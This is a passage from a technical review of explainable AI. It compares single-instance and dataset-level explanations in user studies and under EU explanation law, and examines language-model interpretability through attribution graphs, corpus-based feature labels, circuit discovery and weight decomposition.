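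Users don't usually know what kind of shortcut to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, added artificial artefacts to training images and confirmed that the resulting networks relied on them. They then tested three types of explanation:

- Saliency maps and other attributions, which explain one prediction.
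- Rankings of the training examples that most influenced one prediction.
- Concept scores, which measure how a class score responds, across many images, when the network's internal activity moves towards a concept such as "striped".

All three were ineffective when the user did not know about the artefact in advance, especially if the artefact was hard to see, such as a blurred background. The attribution methods also raised false alarms by marking an artefact that the network did not use.

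Explaining the model on more inputs was therefore not enough to solve the problem. Concept scores cover a whole class, but the user has to supply example images of each concept. Someone who has never thought of background blur will not collect blurry images to test for it.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) criticises these measurements and proposes one based on information theory instead. It finds that explanations often contain substantial information about a network's shortcuts, but in a form people usually can't see. If so, both results can be right, and the remedy is to have a program search the explanations, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did when they clustered heatmaps.

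*Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) applies a similar idea to sound. Its program looks for concepts that recur across the explanations of many recordings. The researchers built datasets with five spurious associations, and their classifiers learned four of them. The program clearly named three of the four and described the other, wind, as a continuous sound. It reported no shortcuts for classifiers that had not learned one.

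This is a small test with planted shortcuts, but it suggests having the program find what the explanations have in common and a person decide whether that is a legitimate reason. For example, a bark that recurs in explanations of "dog" is good evidence, but recurring wind is probably a shortcut.

*DEXTER* (2025) generates text reports about what an image classifier relies on overall. In one part of its user study of 100 crowd workers, participants saw reports on classifiers trained with and without a gender bias and rated from 1 to 5 how well each report reflected the presence or absence of bias. These ratings can show whether a report communicates a bias clearly, but participants already knew what to look for, which made their task easier than finding the bias themselves.

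### Predicting the model's output

Researchers often test people's understanding of a model by asking them to predict its behavior. *Rules or Weights?* (2026) describes two such tasks. In *forward simulation*, a person sees an input and predicts the output. In *counterfactual simulation*, the person changes a feature of the input to get a different output. Some studies use a variant in which the researchers change the input and the person predicts the new output.

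In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) used forward simulation and this variant to compare five types of explanation: LIME, anchors, prototypes, paths to the model's decision boundary, and a combination of all four. They collected more than 2,100 responses from students about classifiers of film reviews and census records.

An explanation can give away the answer to a forward test. If LIME's bars for a review all point towards "positive", a participant can predict "positive" without understanding the model. Hase and Bansal therefore showed explanations only while participants studied examples, then tested them on new inputs without explanations. They also balanced the test inputs between cases the model got right and cases it got wrong, so that participants could not do well just by giving the correct label.

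Most of the explanations had no clear effect. LIME improved predictions for the census records by about 11 percentage points, but not for the film reviews. Prototypes helped in the counterfactual test. Participants' ratings of the explanations did not predict which ones would help them.

LIME's mixed result may depend on how well an explanation of one input applies to the next. Every census record has the same features, so a large weight for education in one explanation is a reasonable clue about the next person. A new film review, however, mostly contains words that did not appear in earlier explanations. The prototypes did best in a test that used inputs close to ones participants had already seen. All five methods explained individual predictions, so the study did not test whether a dataset-level explanation would have worked better.

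*How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024) reviews 68 user studies of saliency maps for images. The maps sometimes improved people's performance, but often had no effect or even made it worse. Benefits were more common when people had to judge the AI, for example by predicting its output, than when they had to judge the image. In tasks about the AI, the maps mostly helped when the AI was wrong, whereas in tasks about the image they mostly helped when the AI was right. The choice of saliency method made surprisingly little difference.

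Saliency maps may not always help someone who wants to foresee errors. In one task in *Sparks of Explainability*, people had to understand a network's failures on ImageNet photos, and the maps did not help them. A map of the image regions a network relies on may be useful when the network relies on snow instead of the wolf in the photo, but it is less useful when the network relies on the right animal and still misclassifies it as a similar species.

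Heatmaps can help an expert who has to check one item at a time. In an experiment by Senoner and colleagues, they helped factory workers inspect circuit boards. Balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to faulty and faultless boards, rose from 88.6% to 96.3%, and the share of defects found rose from 82.0% to 93.0%. The heatmaps showed the workers where to look, and they could then check the board themselves without understanding the whole model.

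More faithful explanations do not always help people predict a model better. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) gave 200 participants explanations that were 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% correct and asked them to predict how a simulated AI would classify artificial time series. The task was abstract so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. Some differences in correctness did not change how well participants predicted the AI. Researchers who rank saliency methods by small differences in faithfulness may therefore be measuring differences that users would never notice.

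### Judging the whole model

People who see explanations of individual decisions tend to form opinions about the whole model. In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik and colleagues (2021) studied how they do this by showing Shapley values for individual predictions to non-technical participants, 40 in moderated sessions and 107 recruited as crowd workers. Participants became less confident that they understood the model once the researchers examined their understanding.

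Psychologists call this an illusion of explanatory depth. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) recounts that people also believe they know how bicycles and zips work until someone asks them for a detailed explanation. Single-instance explanations may encourage the illusion because each one is complete and easy to follow. A list of contributions that adds up exactly to the score fully accounts for that score, so a reader may not notice that the list leaves out almost everything about other inputs.

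Dataset-level explanations can also produce false confidence. *Evaluation of Human-Understandability of Global Model Explanations using Decision Tree* (2023) compared dataset-level and single-instance explanations for people without medical or technical expertise, using decision trees that predict the risk of heart disease. Most participants preferred the dataset-level explanations. When the explanations were more complex, participants misinterpreted them more often but did not find them significantly harder to understand.

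An older result suggests that it matters when people are asked about explanations. *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2021) reports an experiment by Alam in which local explanations made people more satisfied with decisions immediately, while global explanations affected how well people felt they understood the system at the end. A study that measures only immediate reactions could therefore favour local explanations.

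The closest recent comparison is *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel, 2026). In August 2026, 128 online participants saw seven plots, four of which explained one prediction and three of which described a model's behaviour over a dataset. Everyone saw each plot twice, once alone and once with a text about it written by the language model GPT-5.6 Sol. Each order was used half the time. After each plot, participants rated two statements from 1 to 5: that they understood how the model works, and that they trusted its prediction.

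The text raised the average rating for understanding from 3.61 to 3.96 and for trust from 3.76 to 4.01. It helped with all seven plots, and the gain did not differ between local and global explanations. People with the least experience of such plots gained the most.

The ratings for the individual plots also allow a rough comparison of the two kinds. These averages combine the ratings with and without the text:

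| Plot | Domain | Understanding | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highlighted words in a biography, for predicting a job | One instance | 4.26 | 4.18 |
| Shapley values for a patient's risk of death | One instance | 3.90 | 3.90 |
| LIME explanation of a heart attack risk | One instance | 3.70 | 3.86 |
| Heatmap of a circuit board | One instance | 3.63 | 3.78 |
| Feature importance for credit risk | Dataset | 3.88 | 3.93 |
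| Partial dependence curves for bike rentals | Dataset | 3.81 | 3.90 |
| One dot per item for every Shapley value, for manufacturing quality | Dataset | 3.32 | 3.65 |

The single-instance plots average 3.87 for understanding and the dataset-level plots 3.67. Almost all of this gap comes from the plot with one dot per item, which shows the size, direction and spread of every feature's effect at once. Without it, the dataset-level average is 3.85. Each plot also came from a different task, so the table cannot separate the effect of the domain from that of the subject or the plot's design. A fair test would compare single-instance and dataset-level explanations of the same model.

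The high ratings for single-instance plots are suspicious because participants rated whether they understood "how the model works", which is a question about the whole model. The highest rating went to a plot of one biography with some words highlighted. Truss and colleagues did not test whether participants could predict the models' outputs, so that rating might reflect understanding or the illusion that Chromik and colleagues found.

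The rise in trust is also hard to interpret. People should trust a prediction more when it is right than when it is wrong, but the experiment measured only how much trust they had. The language model was told to mention relevant improvements in accuracy, and its text about the circuit board included the inspectors' results from Senoner and colleagues' experiment. Those results would give even a reader who ignored the heatmap a reason to trust the system.

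Truss and colleagues estimate that 0.24 of the 0.26-point gain in trust came through greater perceived understanding. The estimate depends on an association between two ratings that the same person gave on the same page. They acknowledge that they did not manipulate understanding separately, so the experiment can't establish that understanding caused the gain in trust. Only 75 participants passed every attention and honesty check, but their results supported the same conclusions.

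Another approach is to ask people which of several models is best. *Conversational Explanations* (2025) showed participants five images on which three classifiers made identical decisions, so only the explanations differed. Participants then had to pick the classifier with the highest accuracy on other images. This is a good objective test of whether someone can judge a whole model from a few single-instance explanations.

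But the researchers had selected images where the more accurate classifiers had more reasonable explanations, so success on this test can show that people know how to read the explanations, not how often five explanations of randomly chosen images would lead someone to the better classifier.

### Why studies disagree

*A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) cites a survey of user studies that found inconsistent results for trust, usability, understanding and performance. Some of the inconsistency comes from treating these as the same outcome. In *I think you need help! Here's why* (2024), people played a game that offered hints when it detected from their faces that they needed help. Local explanations affected their trust in the timing of the hints but not in the quality of the recommended moves. Measuring only overall trust in the system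 would have hidden this difference.

Studies disagree about whether adding global explanations to local ones helps. In some studies, global explanations helped people understand the model and avoid trusting it too much, while in others they only added work. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, attribute this disagreement mainly to the type of data. Someone predicting from a table whether a defendant will reoffend can't tell from the table alone how each number affects the prediction, whereas someone given a text can read it and judge the recommendation for themselves.

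This is plausible, but the evidence is thin, with only two studies on each side. The survey classifies one of the two studies that found no benefit as using text or images and the other as using numerical data, which does not fit the explanation. It also cites one of the favourable studies elsewhere as evidence that global explanations had no effect.

The evidence that it matters who the participants are is somewhat stronger. Ziadeh and Knoche collected nine studies in which people accepted an AI's recommendations too readily and four in which they did not. Five of the nine recruited crowd workers, who gain little from thinking hard about, for example, whether a stranger should get bail. The four studies in which people did not accept recommendations too readily all recruited experts and gave them tasks from their own work. Because these four studies had both experts and realistic tasks,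 it is unclear which made the difference. Only 12 of the 41 papers in the review tested a system with the experts it was meant for.

Experts and novices may also need different kinds of explanation. Ziadeh and Knoche conclude that people who know a field well can often judge a case from the raw data, so they rely less on explanations of single recommendations and more on explanations of how the model works overall. The circuit board inspectors are a counterexample, since they were experts and gained a lot from single-instance maps. However, their task was a visual search, where being shown the right place saves effort even for an expert.

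### Contesting one decision

Someone who wants to challenge a decision needs to know what decided their own case, and in the European Union they have a right to find out. The leading judgment concerns a woman in Austria known as CK. A mobile phone operator refused her a €10-a-month contract on the basis of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, which told her that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting". According to the Austrian court, the information she received even suggested that she was creditworthy.

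The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that this includes a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to the person's data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so that the person can understand and contest the decision.

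A complete description of the model does not meet this standard on its own. The Court held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step would be intelligible enough. But it said the Austrian court could find it sufficient to tell CK how far a change in her data would have led to a different result.

A single-instance explanation can therefore be enough. Suppose the company tells an applicant that she would have been accepted with a monthly income of €1,900 instead of €1,500. She can use this counterfactual to check whether the company had her income right or to argue that it ignored some of her earnings. An individual conditional expectation curve, which shows how her score changes with her income, would give her more of the same kind of information.

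The words "actually applied" also rule out an explanation that sounds reasonable but misdescribes the decision, as a LIME surrogate can. A counterfactual is easier to defend because one can verify it by running the model on the changed data. It is still incomplete, since the applicant learns one change that would have been enough, but not whether a different address would also have changed the result.

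Legal experts seem to share this preference for explanations of the individual case. In *The explanation dialogues* (2025), they assessed several explanations of a credit decision in light of the GDPR. Some found a global summary of Shapley values completely unhelpful for understanding the decision. Most found the local Shapley values helpful to some degree, and participants also found counterfactuals helpful. All the explanations left some questions unanswered, and some participants suggested combining global and local ones. The study collected expert opinions, so it does not show which explanation would help an applicant win a dispute.

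The EU's AI Act adds a second right. Article 86, as published by the AI Act Service Desk, lets people ask whoever used a high-risk AI system to explain the system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision. The right applies when the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. It covers the areas listed in Annex III, such as employment, education and access to essential services, but not critical infrastructure.

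Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide a right to an explanation. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, takes this to mean that the GDPR comes first. The GDPR's rules cover decisions based solely on automated processing, while Article 86 also covers decisions that a person makes using an AI system's output. When a person makes the decision, a list of feature contributions answers only part of the request. It may help explain the main elements of the decision, but it doesn't show whether the official could overrule the score or ever does.

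It is not entirely clear when people can start relying on Article 86. The amended *Article 113* makes the AI Act generally applicable from 2 August 2026, and Article 86 is not among the exceptions. But the Future of Privacy Forum explains in *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) that a law adopted that summer postponed until 2 December 2027 the rules that classify the systems in Annex III as high-risk. Article 86 is therefore formally in force, but a company could argue that none of those systems legally counts as high-risk yet. The GDPR right does not depend on this classification.

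Neither right helps an applicant much in showing that a model treats a whole group unfairly. The counterfactual about income would be equally true if the company required €1,900 from women and €1,500 from men. Someone would need results for many people to discover that difference. In CK's case, a court-appointed expert had proposed that the company also disclose a list of the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. The Court of Justice ruled that if a company believes such information contains trade secrets or other people's protected data, it must give the information to the supervisory authority or court, which decides how much the applicant may see.

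The AI Act assigns more of this work to regulators. *Meaningful XAI Based on User-Centric Design Methodology* (2023) notes that the draft Act required extensive technical documentation of high-risk systems, which amounts to a global explanation. That requirement is also among the postponed rules, so it will not apply to Annex III systems until December 2027.

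## How does the same choice arise with language models?

A language model splits a prompt into words and word fragments called tokens, then gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. LIME and Shapley values can estimate which words in the prompt made an answer more likely. Researchers often also want to know how the model got from those words to the answer, so they describe its internal parts and how they affect each other.

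Researchers studying a language model also have to choose which inputs their explanation covers. A part of the model can do one thing on one prompt and something else on another, so their description of it depends on whether they study it on a single prompt, a set of similar prompts or a large collection of text.

### Tracing one prompt

An *attribution graph* is a diagram of a model's internal steps from one prompt to one output token. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, introduced these graphs. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) used them to study Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku.

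A graph of the model's own neurons would be hard to read, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The method therefore starts by replacing them:

1. Train a second network, a *cross-layer transcoder*, to reproduce the outputs of the model's MLP layers, which process the information at each token. The transcoder does this with *features*, units that are inactive on most text and often respond to something recognisable, such as Texas. The version for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features.
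2. Run the prompt and correct the transcoder's mistakes. Wherever its output differs from the original, add an "error node" to make up the difference. Copy the attention patterns, which determine how information moves between tokens, from the original model. On this prompt, the resulting *local replacement model* has exactly the same output as the original.
3. Calculate how strongly each active feature affects later features and the output.
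4. Remove features and connections that have little influence on the output. This typically removes about nine tenths of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by 20%.
5. Label the remaining features and group those with similar roles by hand.
6. Test the graph by changing features in the original model.

In step 3, the direct effect of feature s on feature t is

> A(s → t) = a_s · w(s → t),

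where a_s is the activity of s, and w(s → t) is the rate at which the input to t rises with a_s. This is gradient times input again, with features instead of pixels. The local replacement model holds the attention patterns and some rescaling steps fixed, which makes the connections between features linear. The direct effects on t therefore add up exactly to its total input.

A feature can also affect the output through other features. To measure its total influence, Ameisen and colleagues take the sizes of the direct effects and scale them so that the effects on any one node add up to 1. They then multiply the scaled effects along each path and add up the products. Suppose the output gets 80% of its input from "say Austin" features and 20% from "Texas" features, and "say Austin" gets half of its input from "Texas". The total influence of "Texas" on the output is then 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6.

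Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". The model might have inferred that Dallas is in Texas, or it might have memorised a similar sentence. In the graph, features for "Dallas" activate features for "Texas", while features for "capital" activate features that make the model output a capital. The "Texas" features and the features for outputting a capital together activate features that make it output "Austin". The model also uses a more direct route alongside this two-step one.

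To test this, they suppressed groups of features by setting their activity to a negative multiple of its normal value. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas" but hardly affected "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed "say a capital", the model answered with something other than a capital. The most convincing test used a second prompt, with Oakland instead of Dallas, to find the features for California. When they suppressed the Texas features in the original prompt and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento".

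Features never have negative activity in normal use, so these edits are off-distribution, like a grey patch on a photo. Lindsey and colleagues also apply each change over a range of layers and block knock-on effects within that range, so direct effects there automatically match the graph and tests of them cannot fail. They therefore put the most weight on changes in the model's output.

### Where the graphs fail

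An attribution graph describes one prompt, because its error nodes and attention patterns come from that prompt. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, such as the tangent to x² at 0.5, which is accurate near one point but can be wrong further away. They tested the local replacement model by making the same changes to it and to the original model. One layer later, the effects were similar (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction), but the differences grew considerably over later layers.

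Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose their published examples from these successes and described them as existence proofs. The Dallas graph is good evidence that the model can reason in two steps, but it doesn't show how often the model does so.

Holding the attention patterns fixed causes some of the failures. When Claude was asked to choose the year World War II ended from three options, the graph traced its answer, "B", to features that respond to the letter B. The graph did not show how Claude identified 1945 as the right year, because that step happened through attention.

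Another prompt, written with scrambled spelling and random capitals, asked for malware. Claude refused, but almost all the nodes for the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace the refusal back to those words.

The graphs also leave out inactive features, which can be important. Claude has "can't answer" features that the names of well-known people suppress. Explaining why it answers a question about Michael Jordan requires knowing that these features would otherwise have been active. To find them, Ameisen and colleagues had to compare the prompt with a second one, about an invented "Michael Batkin".

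### Labelling parts from a corpus

The feature labels in an attribution graph come from many texts other than the prompt being explained. To label a feature, researchers run the model on a corpus (a large collection of texts), list the passages where the feature is most active and look for what they have in common. A single-instance explanation therefore relies on dataset-level explanations of its features, and on the corpus used to produce them.

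Researchers had long labelled individual neurons in this way. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, tested the procedure on BERT, an earlier language model. They used BERT to turn each sentence x into a list of 768 numbers, e(x), one for each neuron in the last layer. If the vector v picks out one neuron, the sentence that activates it most is

> argmax over x in S of e(x) · v,

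where S is the corpus. They kept BERT the same and changed only S. These were the results for neuron 221:

| Corpus | Sentences that activated neuron 221 most |
|---|---|
| Questions from the website Quora | Questions about the meaning of songs |
| Wikipedia passages | Historical events, in sentences that begin with a date |
| Novels | Characters taking something out of a coat, pocket or briefcase |

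Someone who used only the Quora questions would probably have called this a neuron for songs. Across four corpora, the neurons in the study averaged 2.5 different patterns each.

The annotators looked at sets of ten sentences without knowing whether these were the top sentences for a neuron or a random selection. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the neurons' sets but only 14% of the randomly selected sets, so the patterns were mostly real. But they also found patterns in 82% of the sets for random mixtures of neurons, so a clear pattern is weak evidence that a neuron is a meaningful unit.

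Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion partly to BERT placing similar sentences close together, so the most extreme sentences in almost any direction tend to resemble each other. Sentences from different corpora also lie in separate regions, so each corpus has its own extremes. Annotators contributed too, with one finding 0.56 patterns per direction and another finding 1.6.

Some directions did keep their meaning. The researchers grouped sentences into five levels by a neuron's activity and checked whether a word became steadily more common or less common from one level to the next. In any one corpus, this held for 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. It held in all four corpora for only 1.9% of pairs, but chance would produce almost none.

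They recommend testing labels on several corpora. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024), a later study of neurons that predict a particular next word, used The Pile, a collection of many smaller datasets. Each set of top prompts came from at least two of these datasets. This helps, but the study acknowledges that a neuron could still be most active in only one kind of text.

### Learned features and their corpus

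A *sparse autoencoder* rewrites a layer's activity as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. Transcoders are similar but predict the layer's output instead. By automated measures, Ameisen and colleagues' features were much easier to interpret than neurons. But the corpus now determines which features the transcoder learns as well as how people label them. The scrambled malware request probably produced so many error nodes because it was unlike the transcoder's training text.

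A label can also be too general. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude completes with the word "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all of them. Each feature they found was active on only some, and features became more specific as the transcoder got larger. Someone who labels one of these features "say 'during'" would wrongly expect it to be active on all twelve.

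Researchers could check feature labels completely in arithmetic, which is rarely possible in other domains. They tested features on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted the results. The plots revealed many mistakes in labels based on passages from the corpus. For example, the researchers had labeled one feature as responding to any sum that ends in 5, when it responded only to adding a number that ends in 6 and one that ends in 9. The passages also made it hard to tell whether a feature responded only to certain inputs or whether those inputs were just common in the corpus. Labels for refusal features are much harder to check, because nobody can list every possible harmful request.

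Language models now write many labels, which makes it practical to test the labels on new text. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) did this for single weights, the numbers that training adjusts. They set a weight to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed most. A language model then proposed 100 short rules for when the weight matters, such as "after a word for speaking".

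To test a rule, the researchers restored the removed weight only where the rule applies, then only where it doesn't. Suppose removing the weight everywhere raises the model's average loss by 0.010. If restoring it where the rule applies reduces this increase to 0.002, the rule recovers 80% of the effect. If restoring it everywhere else reduces the increase only to 0.009, the rule misses 10%. A rule passes if it recovers at least 75% of the effect, misses at most 25% and applies to no more than half of the text.

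The table shows the share of nonzero weights for which a rule passed. In the "sparse" models, training forced about 98% or 99% of the weights to be zero.

| Model | On the text used to write the rule | On new text | Reliably, over ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, trained on Python code | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, trained on simple stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Ordinary, trained on simple stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
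| Ordinary, trained on The Pile | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The last column suggests that single weights are the wrong unit for explaining ordinary models. Even the strictest test used new samples of the same kind of text, so a label could pass it and still fail on another corpus, as BERT's did.

### Circuits averaged over similar prompts

Researchers often study a task, which is broader than one prompt but much narrower than a corpus. They look for a *circuit*, a small set of components and connections that is enough for the model to perform the task. In one common task, a prompt mentions that Mary and John went to a store and breaks off at "John gave an apple to", which the model should complete with "Mary".

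The usual procedure is to write many prompts of this kind, score every connection on every prompt, average the scores and keep the connections with the highest averages. Researchers then disable everything else and measure

> faithfulness = ( m(C) − m(∅) ) / ( m(G) − m(∅) ),

where m is how strongly the model favours the right answer over a wrong one. G is the whole model, C is the circuit alone, and ∅ is the model with every component disabled. A score of 1 means the circuit does as well as the whole model.

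Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) show in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* that this average can combine separate mechanisms, much as a flat partial dependence curve can combine opposite slopes. They used two unrelated tasks, adding numbers and remembering which object is in which box, and looked for circuits containing 5% of the connections in Llama-3.1-8B.

| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on boxes |
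|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The mixed circuit scores well on both tasks because it contains parts of both original circuits. Of its connections, 55% appeared only in the box circuit, 15% only in the addition circuit, 28% in both and 2% in neither. A researcher who saw only its faithfulness scores could easily mistake it for a single mechanism.

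Researchers are unlikely to mix addition and boxes by accident, but prompts for the same task can also differ. Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of four tasks, for example by adding a third person or changing an active sentence to a passive one. They made 136 comparisons between variants in three models. In 43, each variant's circuit worked on the other's prompts. In 86, only one of the two circuits did, and in 7, neither did. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit for recalling the first object in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on that task but only 0.27 when the question was about the eighth object.

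To fix this, they cluster the prompts by their connection scores before averaging, much as Lapuschkin and colleagues clustered heatmaps. They treat the clusters as hypotheses about where the model uses different mechanisms, and test them by measuring how well each cluster's circuit works on the other clusters.

*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) traces a circuit for each prompt instead of averaging over prompts. On the Mary and John task, GPT-2's circuits fell into two groups according to the order of the names. Pythia-160M's circuits formed more groups, which mostly depended on the wording.

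In GPT-2, one attention head that copies the right name to the output appears in both groups but receives different information in each. With the prompt "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", it receives a signal that marks Kelly as the second item in a pair. When the right name comes first, that signal would pick out the wrong person, and the head uses more general cues about sentence structure. A circuit diagram showing only the head would leave out this difference.

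But circuits that look different can work the same way. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a copying task, using tokens that were common or rare in the training data. The circuits for rare tokens were larger and had different connections, but circuits found on one group of tokens generally worked on the others. In every model except the smallest, a core that most groups shared was enough for at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Even repeated searches on the same kind of prompt returned different circuits.

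These differences came largely from the search, which has to choose between connections that can do the same job. The tests could detect real differences. When Makou and colleagues also trained small models to use two separate rules, the circuits differed in what they did as well as how they looked. Swapping circuits between groups of prompts, as Rai and colleagues did, therefore gives much better evidence of separate mechanisms than comparing diagrams does.

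### Joining many prompts

Some work in 2026 combines the attribution graphs of several prompts. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) takes one fact, phrases it in m ways and gives each feature a score Φ_p on each phrasing p. It then combines the scores with a power mean:

> M = ( (1/m) Σ Φ_p^ρ )^(1/ρ).

Suppose one feature scores 1 on each of four phrasings, while another scores 4 on one phrasing and 0 on the rest. Both have an ordinary average of 1. With ρ = 1/2, the first scores 1 and the second 0.25, so this setting favours features that recur across phrasings. With ρ = 2, the second scores 2, so this setting favours features that score high on even one phrasing. *Circuit-Diff* reports scores for both settings, but it discards any feature whose direction changes between phrasings, which leaves out effects that depend on the wording.

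*Prompt PerturbAItions* (2026) tracks such changes by comparing graphs for altered versions of a prompt. It separates "core" nodes, whose activity is stable, from "variant" nodes.

Grouping and labelling features by hand would take too long for thousands of graphs. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) automates this with a language model and uses the results to search for interesting graphs. The test covered 15 reference graphs from one model, and the labels were too coarse to capture how the model does arithmetic. None of these three projects describes a whole model, but automatic labels would make it easier to compare graphs across a much wider range of prompts.

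### Starting from the weights

Ameisen and colleagues calculate a "virtual weight" between two features from the direction in which one writes information and the direction in which the other reads it. This weight is the same for every prompt, so the connections between features might seem to explain the model without any prompts.

Unfortunately, many large virtual weights have no effect in practice, because they connect features that are never active together. Ameisen and colleagues correct for this by bringing the corpus back in:

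> corrected weight = V(s, t) · E[a_s a_t] / E[a_t],

where V(s, t) is the virtual weight, a_s and a_t are the features' activities, and E is the average over a corpus. If s and t are never active together, the result is zero. This removes many meaningless connections, but it also removes an important kind of real one. If s always prevents t from becoming active, the two are never active together either.

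Restricting the domain worked better. When the researchers kept only features active on at least 10 of the 10,000 sums, most connections made sense. Features for particular numbers fed features for pairs of digits, which fed features for the sum. This explains how the model adds two numbers below 100 in general, rather than how it does one calculation.

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) split 24 weight matrices of a small language model, with 67 million parameters, into simple parts that add up to the original weights. Training encourages the model to need as few parts as possible on any input. This produced about 10,000 usable parts, of which an average of 205 mattered for any one token.

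They also set out a condition for combining explanations of single prompts. The output must stay the same when one removes only some of the unneeded parts, as well as when one removes them all. Suppose part A raises a score by 3 and part B lowers it by 3. On the first prompt, removing both changes nothing, so an explanation might leave both out. If the explanation of a second prompt includes A but not B, the combined explanation includes A alone, and the first prompt's score is then 3 too high.

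Bushnaq and colleagues therefore require that removing any combination of the unneeded parts changes the output very little. During training, they search for the combination that changes it most. If the condition holds, the parts needed for two prompts can be combined and still give approximately the right output on both, and the same applies as more prompts are added.

So far, the condition holds only partly. The model's probabilities differed from the original's by a KL divergence of 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for a damaging combination, but by 40.2 after 320 steps. The researchers don't know how much robustness is enough, and full robustness may be too strict, since a search can find combinations that would never matter in practice.

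The parts are also an imperfect copy of the model. With only the needed parts switched on, the copy predicted text about as well as the original had after 12% of its training compute. Still, the parts were useful for more than description, since the researchers changed how the model predicts emoticons by editing one of them. They traced only a few behaviours, such as closing brackets and choosing "his" or "her", and did not combine these into an explanation of the whole model.

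This approach also requires choosing a domain, because training determines which parts are needed by running the model on text. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that using a narrower set of texts could reduce the computation needed to answer a specific question. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, tie each part of the weights to the features it reads or writes. They demonstrate this on Qwen-3-8B, a model more than a hundred times as large, and use it to recover mechanisms behind the circuit for the Mary and John task.
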